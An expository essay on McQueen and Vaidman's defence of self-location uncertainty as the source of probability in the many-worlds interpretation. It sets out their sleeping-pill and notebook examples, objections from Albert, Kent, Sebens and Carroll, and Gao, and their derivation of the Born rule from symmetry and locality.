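# McQueen and Vaidman's defence of self-location uncertainty as the source of probability in the many-worlds interpretation

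## What probability could mean if every outcome happens

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own world. The American physicist Hugh Everett published the idea in 1957. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), accepting the extra worlds lets physicists remove fundamental randomness and action at a distance from physics. The best-known difficulty concerns probability. Physicists test quantum mechanics largely through the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, and if every outcome is certain to occur, it is unclear what those probabilities mean.

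Kelvin McQueen is a philosopher at Chapman University and Lev Vaidman is a physicist at Tel Aviv University. They argue in *In defence of the self-location uncertainty account of probability* (2018) that a believer in many worlds can answer the difficulty. An observer who has split between worlds can be uncertain which one she is in, and on their account quantum probability measures that uncertainty. The paper appeared in a journal in 2019, but Vaidman proposed its central idea in 1998.

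### One measurement, two worlds

An electron has a property, spin, which always turns out to be either "up" or "down" when a physicist measures it along a vertical axis. Before the measurement the electron need not be in either state. A physicist can prepare it in a superposition, a state that combines the two:

(1/√3) |↑⟩ + √(2/3) |↓⟩

The numbers in front of the two terms are their amplitudes, which are complex numbers in general but real here. Under the Born rule, which Max Born introduced in 1926, the probability of an outcome is the squared absolute value of its amplitude. This gives 1/3 for up and 2/3 for down, and physicists who repeat such an experiment many times find up in about a third of the runs. Adlam and Barandes (2026), who reject the many-worlds interpretation in *Against Many Worlds*, stress how secure the rule is, since experiments agree with its predictions to thirteen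 decimal places in some cases.

The trouble starts with the detector. The Schrödinger equation, the basic law of change in quantum mechanics, is deterministic, and when one applies it to the detector and to the person reading it, they join the superposition:

(1/√3) |↑⟩ |detector: up⟩ |observer sees up⟩ + √(2/3) |↓⟩ |detector: down⟩ |observer sees down⟩

Textbooks deal with this by adding a second law, under which a measurement collapses the state at random to one of the two terms, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Everett left this law out, so both terms remain. Air, light and everything else that touches the detector quickly become correlated with its reading, a process called decoherence. After that, the two terms no longer interfere noticeably. Each describes a world in which the detector has one reading and the observer has seen it. Neither observer notices anything odd, because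 each sees only one result.

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, separates two objections to probability in this picture. The first, the incoherence problem, is that it is unclear what the probability could be a probability of. A gambler at a roulette table doesn't know the exact motion of the ball, and in a collapse theory only one of the possible results occurs. In Everett's picture they all occur, and the experimenter can know the whole quantum state beforehand. The second objection is quantitative. Even if "probability" has some sense here, it is unclear why the probability of up should be 1/3, when the simplest count gives two worlds and therefore a probability of 1/2.

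Adlam and Barandes press the incoherence problem with the example of a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. The 43 per cent is only a fraction until someone draws a marble, and in the many-worlds interpretation nobody draws a world. The main rival to McQueen and Vaidman's treatment of the probability's value comes from David Deutsch and David Wallace, who derive the Born rule from principles of rational decision. McQueen and Vaidman use symmetry and locality instead, but they need to establish what the probability is about before they can argue for its value.

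### The sleeping pill

In *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron* (1998), Vaidman first described a neutron that could feel and think. The neutron becomes two neutrons when it meets a beam splitter, a device that sends part of its quantum wave towards one detector and part towards another. An onlooker identifies each neutron by its location, so for him the neutron at the first detector is there with probability one. But if the neutron took a sleeping pill beforehand and wakes inside a detector with its eyes still shut, it can ask which detector it is in without knowing the answer.

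In the later paper, an experimenter takes the neutron's place. She measures the spin without looking at the result and falls asleep. Helpers then carry her to room A if the result was up and to room B if it was down. The rooms are identical inside. For the electron above, the final state has a term with amplitude 1/√3 in which a sleeper is in room A, and a term with amplitude √(2/3) in which a sleeper is in room B. Each of the two "descendants", as McQueen and Vaidman call them, can ask on waking, "Which room am I in?" The question has a definite answer that she does not know. She may know the complete quantum state of the universe, including that there is a woman in each room, and still not know which of the two she is, so her only uncertainty is about her own location.

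McQueen and Vaidman postulate that the probability of finding oneself in a world with a given set of outcomes is the squared absolute value of that world's amplitude. They call this the probability postulate. Under it, each descendant should assign a probability of 1/3 to being in room A and 2/3 to being in room B, even the one who is in room A. The postulate plays the role of the Born rule, but it concerns an observer's place among worlds rather than a physical process. It also gives outsiders no probability. Vaidman (2016) points out in *All is Psi* that a friend who stays away from the rooms has no corresponding question to ask, and splits only when he contacts the sleeper.

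McQueen and Vaidman agree with the objectors that there can be no uncertainty about the future before a measurement. They write that asking how probable a result is in a future measurement "makes no sense". The experimenter knows that one descendant will get the result "up" and another "down", and she does not become one rather than the other. Vaidman had been more lenient in his own work. In 1998 he attributed the ignorance of the two awakened neutrons to the neutron that entered the beam splitter, because both hold the same belief, and in *All is Psi* he still assigned the descendants' probability to the experimenter before the measurement. In the joint paper, she assigns no probabilities to the results before she measures.

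She still has to decide what to bet before the experiment. Suppose someone offers her a 60-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the spin is down. When her descendants wake, each assigns a probability of 2/3 to being in the down world, so each values the ticket at about 67 cents and is glad to own it. They agree because they inherited the same dispositions from her. McQueen and Vaidman argue that, since her descendants will collect or lose the money, it is rational for her to bet as they would want her to have bet, which is exactly how someone who believes in collapse would bet.

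McQueen and Vaidman offer the experimenter another reason. Vaidman calls the squared absolute amplitude of a world its measure of existence. The down world has twice the measure of the up world, so there is in some sense more of it, and McQueen and Vaidman suggest that this "may make" her care more about her descendant there. Some caution is warranted, because nobody can feel a world's measure. A neutron with a tiny measure has the same mass and moves the same way as any other. Vaidman (2014), in *Quantum Theory and Determinism*, adds that no experiment an observer can perform distinguishes a large measure from a small one. He did, however, find a fanciful case in which the measure of one's present world would matter to a bet. A being with the technology to make whole worlds interfere could completely overturn the odds for someone whose world had a measure of a half or less, but could only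 partly shift them for someone whose world had more.

Betting according to the wishes of one's descendants usually leads to the same choices as betting according to the measure of existence. The two differ when some descendants do not survive. A descendant who dies never wakes to wish for anything, so the wishes of those who do wake give the experimenter no reason to avoid a game that will kill her in most worlds by measure. In *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* (2001), Vaidman refuses to play precisely because the worlds with dead successors have a large measure, so his concern for those worlds does not rest on uncertainty.

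### Does the uncertainty come too late?

In *After Physics* (2015), the philosopher of physics David Albert objected that the uncertainty of the waking descendants "comes too late in the game". He argued that probability should be there before the experimenter measures, when she is uncertain about nothing. McQueen and Vaidman reply by rejecting his assumption that the experimenter must have been unsure of whatever her descendants are unsure of. In their view, she knows what will happen when she applies her caring measure.

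The denial conflicts with reflection, the principle that a person who knows what her later and no less rational self will believe should believe it already. The experimenter knows that every descendant will wake with a credence of 1/3 in "my result is up", but she does not hold that credence now. The philosopher Peter Lewis argued in *Probability, Self-Location, and Quantum Branching*, which he presented at conferences in 2008, that probabilities of self-location typically violate reflection. This is less of a problem for McQueen and Vaidman than it sounds, because before the measurement no single result is the experimenter's, so she is not missing a belief that she ought to have had.

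Lewis's own objection about timing is harder to answer. Lewis (2006), in *Uncertainty and probability for branching selves*, argued that this sort of uncertainty can't yield predictions, because the observer may be unsure what has happened but is not unsure what will happen, and decisions are about what will happen. McQueen and Vaidman reply that the numbers represent how much the experimenter cares about each descendant, and so can be used to predict which bets she will place. That is true, but it doesn't meet Lewis's demand for a prediction of the experiment's results.

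Wallace's more practical worry, in *Epistemology Quantized* (2006), was that in most experiments that test quantum mechanics, the gap between running the experiment and seeing the result is too short for anyone to be uncertain. He therefore called Vaidman's probabilities "somewhat contrived entities" on which to rest the evidence for the theory. Albert had a similar reaction when an audience member raised the sleeping pill at a conference, answering that there won't be a period when you are saying to yourself "I wonder what's going on" (*Transcript discussion Albert*, 2007).

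McQueen and Vaidman respond that such uncertainty is widespread. Someone reading the methods section of a published experiment has usually split already, and she can apply the postulate to the results until she reads them. Her ignorance, unlike the sleeper's, would vanish if she knew the full quantum state, but McQueen and Vaidman apply the postulate to both. They also agree with the philosopher Paul Tappenden that even when an observer has no time to be uncertain, it is enough to consider a hypothetical observer who has split but not yet looked at the result.

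Vaidman (2025), in *Probability of Self-Location in the Framework of the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, concedes somewhat more to Wallace. He says that most experiments have no stage at which the observers have split but don't yet know the outcome, and that the postulate does not formally yield the Born rule for those experiments. He covers them with a plausibility argument that blindfolding the observers should not change the statistics of their results, in particular because such an effect could lead to faster-than-light signals.

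This is a good argument about statistics, but an experimenter who looks straight away still has no moment of uncertainty. The 60-cent ticket shows why that matters. Her descendants agree on what the ticket is worth only until they look. Then one has gained 40 cents and wishes she had bought more tickets, while the other has lost 60 cents and wishes she had bought none. Without a blindfolded stage, the experimenter has to act on wishes that her descendants would have had under a blindfold but never did have. Perhaps she should, but that is a further principle, which the plausibility argument does not establish.

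### Can care stand in for a forecast?

Greaves gives two reasons why believers in many worlds need probability, or something very like it. They need it to guide their actions and to test the theory. People ordinarily count a probabilistic theory as confirmed when it gave a high probability to what they then observed. Without some interpretation of the amplitudes, an observer can predict little more about her own branch than that anything is possible.

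Caring about one's futures can guide action, and Greaves relies on this care without any uncertainty before or after the measurement. In her view, a rational believer in many worlds should feel that she knows exactly what will happen, care about all her futures, and weight them by squared amplitude. It is hard to say why the believer should use that weight and no other. Albert's counterexample is a man who weights his future selves by how fat they will be. As Albert explained in the 2007 discussion, the man need not have a taste for fatness. He is indifferent between certainly being fat and certainly being thin. Fatness only determines how much each branch counts in his decisions, and it is not obvious what mistake he has made.

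David Papineau, commenting on Albert's talk, distinguished caring that goes with wanting, which is a matter of taste, from caring that goes with expecting, which is supposed to respond to features of the world. Weighting by squared amplitude has to be the second kind, or someone who uses the fatness measure instead merely has unusual tastes. Papineau did not think anyone could justify the weighting from deeper principles. But he thought nobody could say why a gambler in a single world should bet with the chances either, so Everett's followers are no worse off. Albert objected to the word "expect", saying that if you split, you should expect each of the results.

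McQueen and Vaidman have an objection to the man with the fatness measure that Greaves lacks. If the probability postulate is right, his descendants will wake in their identical rooms, set their credences by squared amplitude, and wish he had bet differently. On this account, the descendants' later uncertainty constrains how much he should care about each of them before the split. Bets made before the split are therefore only as well founded as the postulate.

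Albert asked why we observe these frequencies rather than others, and how much an observer cares about a world cannot explain the results she has recorded. McQueen and Vaidman instead rely on the postulate, applied after the measurements. An observer who repeats a measurement many times and compares her records with the Born rule is testing a claim about which world she is likely to be in. On their account, a physicist who says that the result "up" has a one-in-three chance tomorrow can therefore mean that her descendants will have reason to hold that credence before they look, and that she should bet accordingly. She cannot mean that "up" might not happen, as a forecaster would mean about rain, because every outcome happens.

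### A probability for future records

Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, tries to give her the forecast back. Like McQueen and Vaidman, Baxter adds the Born probabilities as a postulate, but he applies it from the standpoint of the observer before the measurement. Take all the later observers who continue the present one, here O↑ and O↓. Let X be the record that each of them bears, so that X has the value "up" at O↑ and "down" at O↓. Baxter's law is then

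Pr(X = i) = |cᵢ|²

where cᵢ is the amplitude of the part of the state with record i. For the electron this gives 1/3 and 2/3. Both later observers exist, and the law does not concern whether a record exists, since each of them certainly will. It concerns which record is local to a future observer, and every such observer has exactly one.

Baxter compares this with dealing the four aces to four players. Each ace is certain to go to somebody, but each player has a 1/4 chance of getting the ace of spades. In the quantum case, "I will record up" misleadingly suggests that the speaker has a single future, so Baxter coins the pronoun "we-I" for a present speaker with several futures.

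The proposal doesn't require observers to take a sleeping pill or be blindfolded for a time, so it answers Wallace's objection. It also gives observers something to test. Two physicists may agree that every sequence of results occurs somewhere but disagree about the probability of the sequence down, down, up. One who uses the Born rule assigns it 4/27, while one who gives both results equal weight assigns it 1/8. They would need many more than three runs to tell which rule fits the results better, but a thousand would be enough.

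Baxter replies to the marble argument by agreeing that a measure over things that all exist is not yet a probability, and says that the postulate is there to make it one. Adlam and Barandes raise a further objection, which would also apply to McQueen and Vaidman's postulate. They say that worlds and observers are not among the basic items of the theory, and that one cannot assign properties to derived things by decree, just as one could not derive tables and chairs from chemistry and then stipulate that they are yellow. Baxter answers that the quantum state already fixes the weight of each record and the postulate only interprets that weight as probability, and a collapse theory has to postulate the same numbers.

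This parity seems right about the numbers, but the card game is less helpful in explaining what the numbers are probabilities of. Before the deal, each player can speak of "the card I shall get" because she is one person who will get one card, and that is what makes 1/4 her chance. Baxter admits that the players are distinct before the deal, whereas the later observers are not distinct before the measurement, but maintains that the probability doesn't depend on this distinctness. McQueen and Vaidman think it does, and they gave up on future-directed probability because the later observers are not yet distinct. Anyone who shares their view will want to know what the present observer is ignorant of. Baxter answers that the observer is ignorant of her future selves' differing records, but the observer could list all of those records before the measurement.

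## When an observer has split, and Kent's objection

Self-location uncertainty requires an observer who has split and does not know which descendant she is. McQueen and Vaidman show when this happens with a story in which a physics professor asks a student to measure the spin of an electron in the state described earlier. The student writes the result in a notebook and leaves it closed on the professor's table. When the professor returns and sees the notebook, he may wonder which world he is in. Whether his question has an answer depends on how the student put the notebook down.

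### Three ways to deliver a notebook

Suppose first that the student lays the notebook parallel to the edge of the table whatever the result. The state is then

(1/√3) |↑⟩ |notebook straight, "up" inside⟩ |professor sees it straight⟩ + √(2/3) |↓⟩ |notebook straight, "down" inside⟩ |professor sees it straight⟩

McQueen and Vaidman count two worlds here, because they require every macroscopic object in a world to have a definite place, and the ink is in different places in the two terms. But the professor's state is the same in both terms, so there is one professor who belongs to both worlds, and "Which world am I in?" has no answer. McQueen and Vaidman therefore say he has no self-location uncertainty. Everett defined worlds relative to an observer, so he would have counted only one world for the professor, who would again have had nothing to be uncertain about.

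Now suppose that the student leaves the notebook straight if the result was up and turns it at an angle if the result was down:

(1/√3) |↑⟩ |notebook straight, "up" inside⟩ |professor sees it straight⟩ + √(2/3) |↓⟩ |notebook turned, "down" inside⟩ |professor sees it turned⟩

The professor splits as soon as he sees the notebook. One descendant sees it straight and the other sees it turned, and each is in a single world. Neither knows the student's code, so neither knows which result is in his notebook. This uncertainty is tainted, because it comes from ignorance of a physical fact. If the descendants knew the full quantum state, they could tell the result from the notebook's angle, but the probability postulate still applies to them.

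To get clean uncertainty, the student always lays the notebook straight but gently rotates the whole building if the result was down:

(1/√3) |↑⟩ |notebook straight, "up" inside⟩ |professor sees it straight⟩ + √(2/3) |↓⟩ |notebook straight, "down" inside, all turned⟩ |professor sees it straight, all turned⟩

The professor's body now points in different directions in the two terms, so there are two professors. Both see a notebook lying straight on a table, and neither could tell whether his building has turned, even if he knew the complete quantum state. The sleeper in one of two identical rooms faces the same kind of uncertainty.

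Vaidman was less strict in 1998, when he wrote that the sleeping pill was "hardly necessary" because in a typical experiment macroscopically different states arise before the observer learns the result. Under the notebook standard, those states aren't enough, because the observer's own state must differ too.

### Ink on paper

The philosopher Charles Sebens and the physicist Sean Carroll also build on Vaidman's idea, but they think that observers are uncertain in the first notebook case too. Carroll and Sebens (2013), in *Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty*, consider the moment when the apparatus and its environment have registered a spin but the observer has not. Leaving out the numerical factors, they write the state in two equivalent ways:

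|O₀⟩ ( |↑⟩ |A↑⟩ |ω↑⟩ + |↓⟩ |A↓⟩ |ω↓⟩ )

= |O₀⟩ |↑⟩ |A↑⟩ |ω↑⟩ + |O₀⟩ |↓⟩ |A↓⟩ |ω↓⟩

Here O₀ is the observer who has not yet looked, A is the apparatus and ω is the environment. Carroll and Sebens say that the observer still has a unique state, "but there are two copies, one in each branch", and that she is therefore uncertain which branch she is on.

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found this assertion peculiar. The second line merely multiplies out the bracket in the first. The symbol for the observer therefore appears twice instead of once, but Kent points out in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty* (2014) that this is only a difference in notation. One could equally say that there is a single observer, who has not interacted with the apparatus and is not uncertain about anything. Kent thinks this reading is simpler and more natural. To rule it out, Sebens and Carroll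 would need a general account of how observers and branches arise from the universal quantum state, and it would have to imply that observers split before they look.

Kent doubts that they can provide one. Sebens and Carroll agree that there is no unique way to divide the state into branches, so Kent asks what objective fact the observer could be ignorant of. He also asks when she splits. If she splits at the instant a distant measurement ends, one has to specify a frame of reference, because relativity has no universal "now", and the measurement would affect her faster than light. If the splitting spreads outwards at the speed of light, it seems to need some mysterious influence to carry it. Perhaps observers were split from birth, with each copy destined to see particular results. Kent also asks what happens when decoherence is only partial or a process reverses itself, and whether observers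 who have split can recombine.

Kent doesn't claim to prove that every idea of this kind must fail, and he explicitly leaves Vaidman's papers aside. McQueen and Vaidman accept his objection in full. They say there is no uncertainty in Carroll and Sebens's state, just as there is none about the notebook that always lies straight. The objection doesn't apply to McQueen and Vaidman's own derivation, because it starts from sleepers in different rooms, whose state can't be factored out of the bracket.

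### Alice and the two displays

Sebens and Carroll might try to answer Kent's objection by starting their derivation from an observer who really has split. McQueen and Vaidman argue that the derivation would then fail.

Sebens and Carroll (2015), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, start from the idea that someone wondering what a detector shows can ignore events elsewhere, such as on Neptune. In their quantum version of this principle, ESP-QM, her credence in a reading may depend only on the reduced density matrix of herself and the detector. A reduced density matrix is the complete quantum description of one part of a larger system, with the rest averaged out. In the example below, it amounts to a list of the joint states of observer and detector, each weighted by its squared amplitude.

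Alice measures a spin that has equal amplitudes for up and down. One display shows the result, and a second shows a heart for up and a diamond for down. She hasn't looked, and her state R is the same in both terms. Leaving out the particle and the environment, which also differ between the terms, the state is

Ψ₁ = (1/√2) |R⟩ |up⟩ |♥⟩ + (1/√2) |R⟩ |down⟩ |♦⟩

If someone had programmed the second display the other way round, the state would have been

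Ψ₂ = (1/√2) |R⟩ |up⟩ |♦⟩ + (1/√2) |R⟩ |down⟩ |♥⟩

The reduced density matrix of Alice and the first display is the same in both cases, so by ESP-QM the probability of "down" is the same. The reduced density matrix of Alice and the second display is also the same, since it contains a heart with weight 1/2 and a diamond with weight 1/2 either way. The probability of a heart must therefore be the same too. But the heart goes with up in Ψ₁ and with down in Ψ₂, which gives

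P(up in Ψ₁) = P(♥ in Ψ₁) = P(♥ in Ψ₂) = P(down in Ψ₂) = P(down in Ψ₁)

Up and down are equally probable, so each has probability 1/2. For probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, Sebens and Carroll add a third display and divide the more probable result into two terms, so that all three terms have equal amplitudes.

McQueen and Vaidman object that Alice has not split in either state, so these probabilities don't refer to anything. They then replace R with R↑ and R↓, two states in which she still hasn't looked but is already entangled with the spin, meaning that her own state differs according to the result. The first display causes no trouble. For Alice and the second display, however, the reduced density matrices now contain

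Ψ₁′: R↑ with ♥ (weight 1/2) and R↓ with ♦ (weight 1/2)

Ψ₂′: R↑ with ♦ (weight 1/2) and R↓ with ♥ (weight 1/2)

These no longer match, because reprogramming the display now changes how it is correlated with Alice. ESP-QM therefore gives no reason to think that the heart has the same probability in both cases, and the chain of equalities fails at a middle step. McQueen and Vaidman conclude that no proof can combine ESP-QM with self-location probability, because the probability makes sense only where the principle does not apply.

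The algebra is right, but this conclusion seems too broad. Sebens and Carroll also propose a stronger principle, that moving the places where an observer might be does not change her credences. Suppose R↑ and R↓ are the same sleeper in two identical rooms, and the second display moves with her. "Alice in room A with a heart" in the first case then differs only in location from "Alice in room B with a heart" in the second, so the stronger principle assigns them the same probability and restores the missing link. This repair would work only for clean uncertainty. It would also rely on a symmetry between places, which makes it similar to McQueen and Vaidman's own derivation.

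Another criticism of ESP-QM doesn't depend on how one counts observers. Dawid and Friederich (2019), in *Epistemic separability and Everettian branches*, argue that ESP-QM isn't a special case of the plausible general principle about ignoring distant events, and that only the empirical success of quantum mechanics, including the Born rule, can motivate it. If they are right, the case for ESP-QM relies partly on the Born rule, which ESP-QM is supposed to yield.

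### Eyeballs and Andromeda

Sebens and Carroll could reply that real observers always split before they know the result. A measuring apparatus at room temperature decoheres in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and the eyes of someone looking directly at a quantum system decohere about as quickly. A thought takes tens of milliseconds. Even a professor who opens the notebook would therefore have a moment after their eyes split and before their mind registers the result.

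McQueen and Vaidman answer that a person is more naturally identified with her cognitive system than with her eyeballs. While only the eyes have split, the cognitive system has a single state, so there is still one observer and no uncertainty. If the eyes do count as part of Alice, the reduced density matrices again fail to match, because the eyes are correlated with the spin. The second answer is better because it works whatever a self is. The stronger principle about location wouldn't help here either, since eyes that have registered "up" differ from eyes that have registered "down" in more than location.

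Sebens and Carroll already make the other reply. They assume that when branching happens anywhere it happens everywhere, so there are two Alices even while their states are identical. People on Earth would then split constantly because of events in the Andromeda galaxy. They call such consequences "psychologically unintuitive but empirically benign", and point out that these events do not change an earthly observer's reduced density matrix. They attribute the same global picture to Vaidman, but this is hard to reconcile with *All is Psi*, where the sleeper's friend does not split until he makes contact.

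McQueen and Vaidman object that global branching brings back a kind of nonlocality that the many-worlds interpretation had removed. It also undermines the idea behind ESP-QM, because it is hard to see why Alice should ignore distant events if they can turn her into two people. In *Global Branching and Everettian Probability*, Gao (2025) adds that global branching conflicts with relativity and with how decoherence works, and that it leaves distant observers with local states that lack the amplitudes needed for the Born rule.

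These are serious objections, but McQueen and Vaidman go too far when they say that global branching has "no apparent independent motivation". Sebens and Carroll motivate it by arguing that if each subsystem branches separately, the number of branches depends on how one chooses to divide the world into subsystems. A small part of a detector might stay in the same state throughout, and it seems wrong to say that it branches when counted as part of the detector but not when counted separately. McQueen and Vaidman's account faces a version of this problem, since they have to decide which subsystem is the observer.

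### What is left of Kent's questions

On McQueen and Vaidman's account, an observer splits when something that differs between the worlds reaches her and changes her state. In a theory with only local interactions, splitting therefore can't spread faster than light. The account doesn't need a special splitting influence or a preferred frame of reference, because light, air and student helpers carry the difference to the observer.

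McQueen and Vaidman only partly answer the question about objective branches. In 1998 Vaidman wrote that a world is "not a physical concept" and depends on the observer's mind, and the joint paper allows that others may define worlds differently. This matters little for the sleeper, since any sensible division will separate room A from room B. The rotated building is a harder case. If the student turns it by the width of an atom, there is presumably still one professor, and if he turns it by several degrees there are two. The state changes smoothly between these cases, and nothing in the account determines when one professor becomes two. Many useful concepts are vague, but here the vagueness affects whether there is a probability at all.

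Vaidman's 1998 paper discusses recombination for his sentient neutron. In an interferometer, which divides a quantum wave and brings it back together, two neutron worlds become one again, and the neutron cannot keep any memory of which path it took. Vaidman sets recombination aside for human observers because he considers it improbable. McQueen and Vaidman discuss neither recombination nor worlds that have only partly decohered, so both questions remain open.

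### Belonging to a branch without knowing which

The philosopher Shan Gao makes a more sweeping objection in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Exist in a Branching Universe?* (2026). Gao argues that no physical system can both belong to a branch and be uncertain which branch it is in. An observer belongs to a branch only if its physical state records the outcome, but it can be uncertain only if it lacks access to that record. Gao concludes that the observer has to consist of a memory module, which holds the record but has no beliefs, and a decision module, which has beliefs but belongs to no branch because it lacks the record. Gao says the two modules are not a single agent unless they exchange information, which would remove the uncertainty.

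Gao applies this to the sleeping-pill experiment, but describes a different experiment from Vaidman's. In Gao's version, the observer takes the pill after the measurement, and it blocks her access to a memory of the outcome. In Vaidman's, the neutron is already asleep when it splits. The experimenter in *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* is also asleep throughout the measurement. Neither has a memory of the outcome to block, so there is no memory module of the kind Gao describes.

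Gao does separately consider an observer whose surroundings determine her branch, as the identical rooms do. Gao replies that the room acts as the memory module. The sleeper alone has no branch, but the sleeper and the room together "know" their branch. But the sleeper and the room together don't know anything that the sleeper doesn't. By the same reasoning, a hiker could never be lost, because she and the forest together would know where she was.

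Gao's own premises also allow for the sleeper's uncertainty. Gao's definition of belonging to a branch includes having a state that is "appropriately correlated" with the outcome, and lying in room A is such a state. Gao also grants that a person's spatial location determines what "I am here" refers to, and that if someone's body divided into two people, each could be genuinely uncertain which one he was.

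The tainted notebook is a counterexample to another step in Gao's argument, the claim that the uncertainty is gone once the record reaches the part of the observer that forms beliefs. The professor sees that the notebook is at an angle, so the record has reached his beliefs, but he still doesn't know the result because he doesn't know the code. Gao's argument is more convincing against Carroll and Sebens's observer, whose state is the same in both branches, but there it adds little to Kent's objection.

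### How many Captain Kirks?

Gao and Vaidman disagree here because they count observers differently. Gao treats the decision module as one state that occurs in both branches, with nothing to single out either occurrence as "this" one. Vaidman counts observers partly by where they are. In *Probability of Self-Location in the Framework of the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, he develops this view from an example of David Albert's. Captain Kirk from *Star Trek* steps into a faulty transporter that produces two Kirks, one in blue and one in green. Both arrive with their eyes closed, and each wonders which Kirk he is. Albert then supposes that a quantum measurement determines the colour of the outfit instead.

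Vaidman agrees the ordinary malfunction produces two Kirks, since two bodies have to be in two places. He thinks the quantum version produces only one, whose outfit is in a superposition of blue and green. This Kirk has no uncertainty until he opens his eyes. To produce two Kirks, the quantum transporter would have to send him to different places, say to the left in green and to the right in blue.

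This verdict relies on defining a self as local in space, local in time and macroscopically different from every other self, even if only in location. Vaidman's test is whether a brief physical measurement could in principle distinguish the agents before they open their eyes, without tracing their histories. Sleepers in different rooms pass this test, but Kirks who differ only in their outfits fail it because the measurement would distinguish only the outfits.

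Vaidman also gives the probability a meaning in terms of bets. Because an onlooker who can see Kirk's outfit could offer him only bets he is sure to lose, Vaidman lets Kirk choose which colour to bet on and keep his choice secret. In the ordinary duplication, each Kirk should then be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if he is right.

Two of the paper's referees asked why location should have a special role. One imagined that the planet's mosquitoes are attracted to blue, so that the Kirk in blue hears buzzing and the Kirk in green hears nothing. Vaidman accepts that there are two Kirks in this case, in the same place but with different experiences. Their uncertainty is tainted by their ignorance of a fact about mosquitoes.

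This definition gives Vaidman a simple answer to Gao. The sleepers count as two because their bodies are in different rooms, even if their minds are exactly alike. The definition is less satisfactory when the body stays where it is. Vaidman says he "would prefer not to consider two" Kirks even if a macroscopic number of molecules in Kirk's brain had become entangled with the colour of his outfit, as long as Kirk's present awareness did not depend on those molecules. By then the branches no longer interfere, and each contains a complete body that is about to open its eyes and see a different colour. Vaidman still counts one Kirk, though he would count two if the transporter had put the bodies a short distance apart.

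That looks like a decision about how to use the word "self", and someone who preferred to count two Kirks would find self-location uncertainty in many more cases. The choice affects ordinary experiments, in which nobody carries the observer to another room, but not the sleeping-pill experiment.

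## Deriving the Born rule from symmetry and locality

The sleepers in rooms A and B can be uncertain about which room they are in, but so far their only reason to assign probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, instead of 1/2 each, is a postulate. McQueen and Vaidman argue for these values from two physical principles, symmetry and locality. They start with collapse theories and then adapt the argument to many worlds.

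### Three wave packets on a circle

Consider a particle whose quantum wave consists of three identical packets, far apart, at points A, B and C on a circle:

(1/√3) ( |a⟩ + |b⟩ + |c⟩ )

Rotating the state by a third of a turn about the centre moves each packet to the next one's place and leaves the state unchanged. Identical detectors at the three points measure simultaneously whether the particle is there, and in a collapse theory exactly one of them clicks. According to the symmetry principle, whatever happens should respect the symmetry of the physical situation. Chance events at the three points can turn out differently, but they must have equal probabilities, so each detector has a 1/3 probability of clicking. With N evenly spaced packets, the probability is 1/N.

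Most states have no such symmetry. Suppose that someone far from A brings the other two packets together shortly before the measurement, so that they interfere and form a single packet at D:

(1/√3) |a⟩ + √(2/3) |d⟩

If merging the packets at B and C made the particle equally likely to be in either remaining packet, the probability at A would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. McQueen and Vaidman show that people could then send messages faster than light. Suppose there are 900 particles, each in the three-packet state. To send a 0, an experimenter leaves the packets at B and C alone, and the observer at A expects to find 300 particles, with a standard deviation of about 14. To send a 1, the experimenter merges the packets, and the observer should find about 450. The difference is more than ten standard deviations, so she could read the message before light from B or C reached her. A smaller change in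 probability would also work with enough particles, because the shift grows in proportion to the number of particles and the standard deviation only as its square root. If merging raised the probability by one percentage point, 90,000 particles would give 900 extra detections at A, with a standard deviation of about 141.

If such signals are impossible, the probability at A must still be 1/3 after the merger. Squeezing or rotating the packet at A cannot change that probability either. Probabilities sum to one, so a change at A would also change the probability elsewhere, which would send a signal from A.

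With many packets on the circle, nobody can merge all the others before light from the operation reaches A. McQueen and Vaidman therefore move the packets a little at a time and treat each new arrangement as a starting state for which they already know the probability at A.

To extend the result to unequal amplitudes, suppose the packet at A has amplitude √(M/N) and there are N − M other packets with amplitude 1/√N. Each of the others has probability 1/N, which leaves M/N for A. For irrational squared amplitudes, McQueen and Vaidman appeal to the continuity of everything in physics, but the argument doesn't need this assumption. One can split a packet into one with a smaller amplitude and a remainder without affecting probabilities elsewhere. The remainder's probability cannot be negative, so a packet with a larger amplitude is at least as probable as one with a smaller amplitude. An irrational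 squared amplitude lies between fractions that are as close to it as one likes, so the packet's probability must lie between the same fractions and therefore equal its squared amplitude.

The last step covers spin. A swap transfers the superposition from the particle's spin to its position:

(α |↑⟩ + β |↓⟩) |ready⟩ → |↑⟩ (α |a⟩ + β |b⟩)

An experimenter then looks for the particle at A and B. The swap followed by the search is a legitimate way to measure the spin, so a direct measurement should give the same probabilities. Vaidman (2020), in *Derivations of the Born Rule*, points out that proofs of this kind tacitly assume that the probability doesn't depend on the measuring procedure. They also assume that it depends only on the quantum state, which allows the packets to move in stages.

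### Alex, Bob, Charlie and Daniel

In the many-worlds interpretation, each of the three detectors clicks in its own world. McQueen and Vaidman place a sleeper beside each one: Alex at A, Bob at B and Charlie at C. Each man sleeps in a "ready" room, and if his detector finds the particle, helpers carry him to an identical "found" room nearby. The three worlds have equal amplitude. When Alex wakes, he knows that exactly one of the three men is in his found room, so the probabilities he assigns to Alex, Bob and Charlie being that man sum to one. By symmetry, each man should assign the same probability to being in his own found room. McQueen and Vaidman conclude that this probability is 1/3.

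Next, someone redirects the packets from B and C so that they interfere and reach a detector at D, where a fourth sleeper, Daniel, is waiting. The reduced density matrix of region A is the same as before:

particle at A, detector clicked, Alex in his found room (weight 1/3)

no particle at A, detector silent, Alex in his ready room (weight 2/3)

Nobody has told Alex about Daniel, so he still assigns 1/3. McQueen and Vaidman say he is still not mistaken, because whatever happens in a region depends only on the quantum description of that region and its immediate vicinity. They call this principle local supervenience. Alex's probability therefore stays at 1/3, and Daniel's probability of being in his own found room is 2/3. The remaining steps are the same as in the collapse theory.

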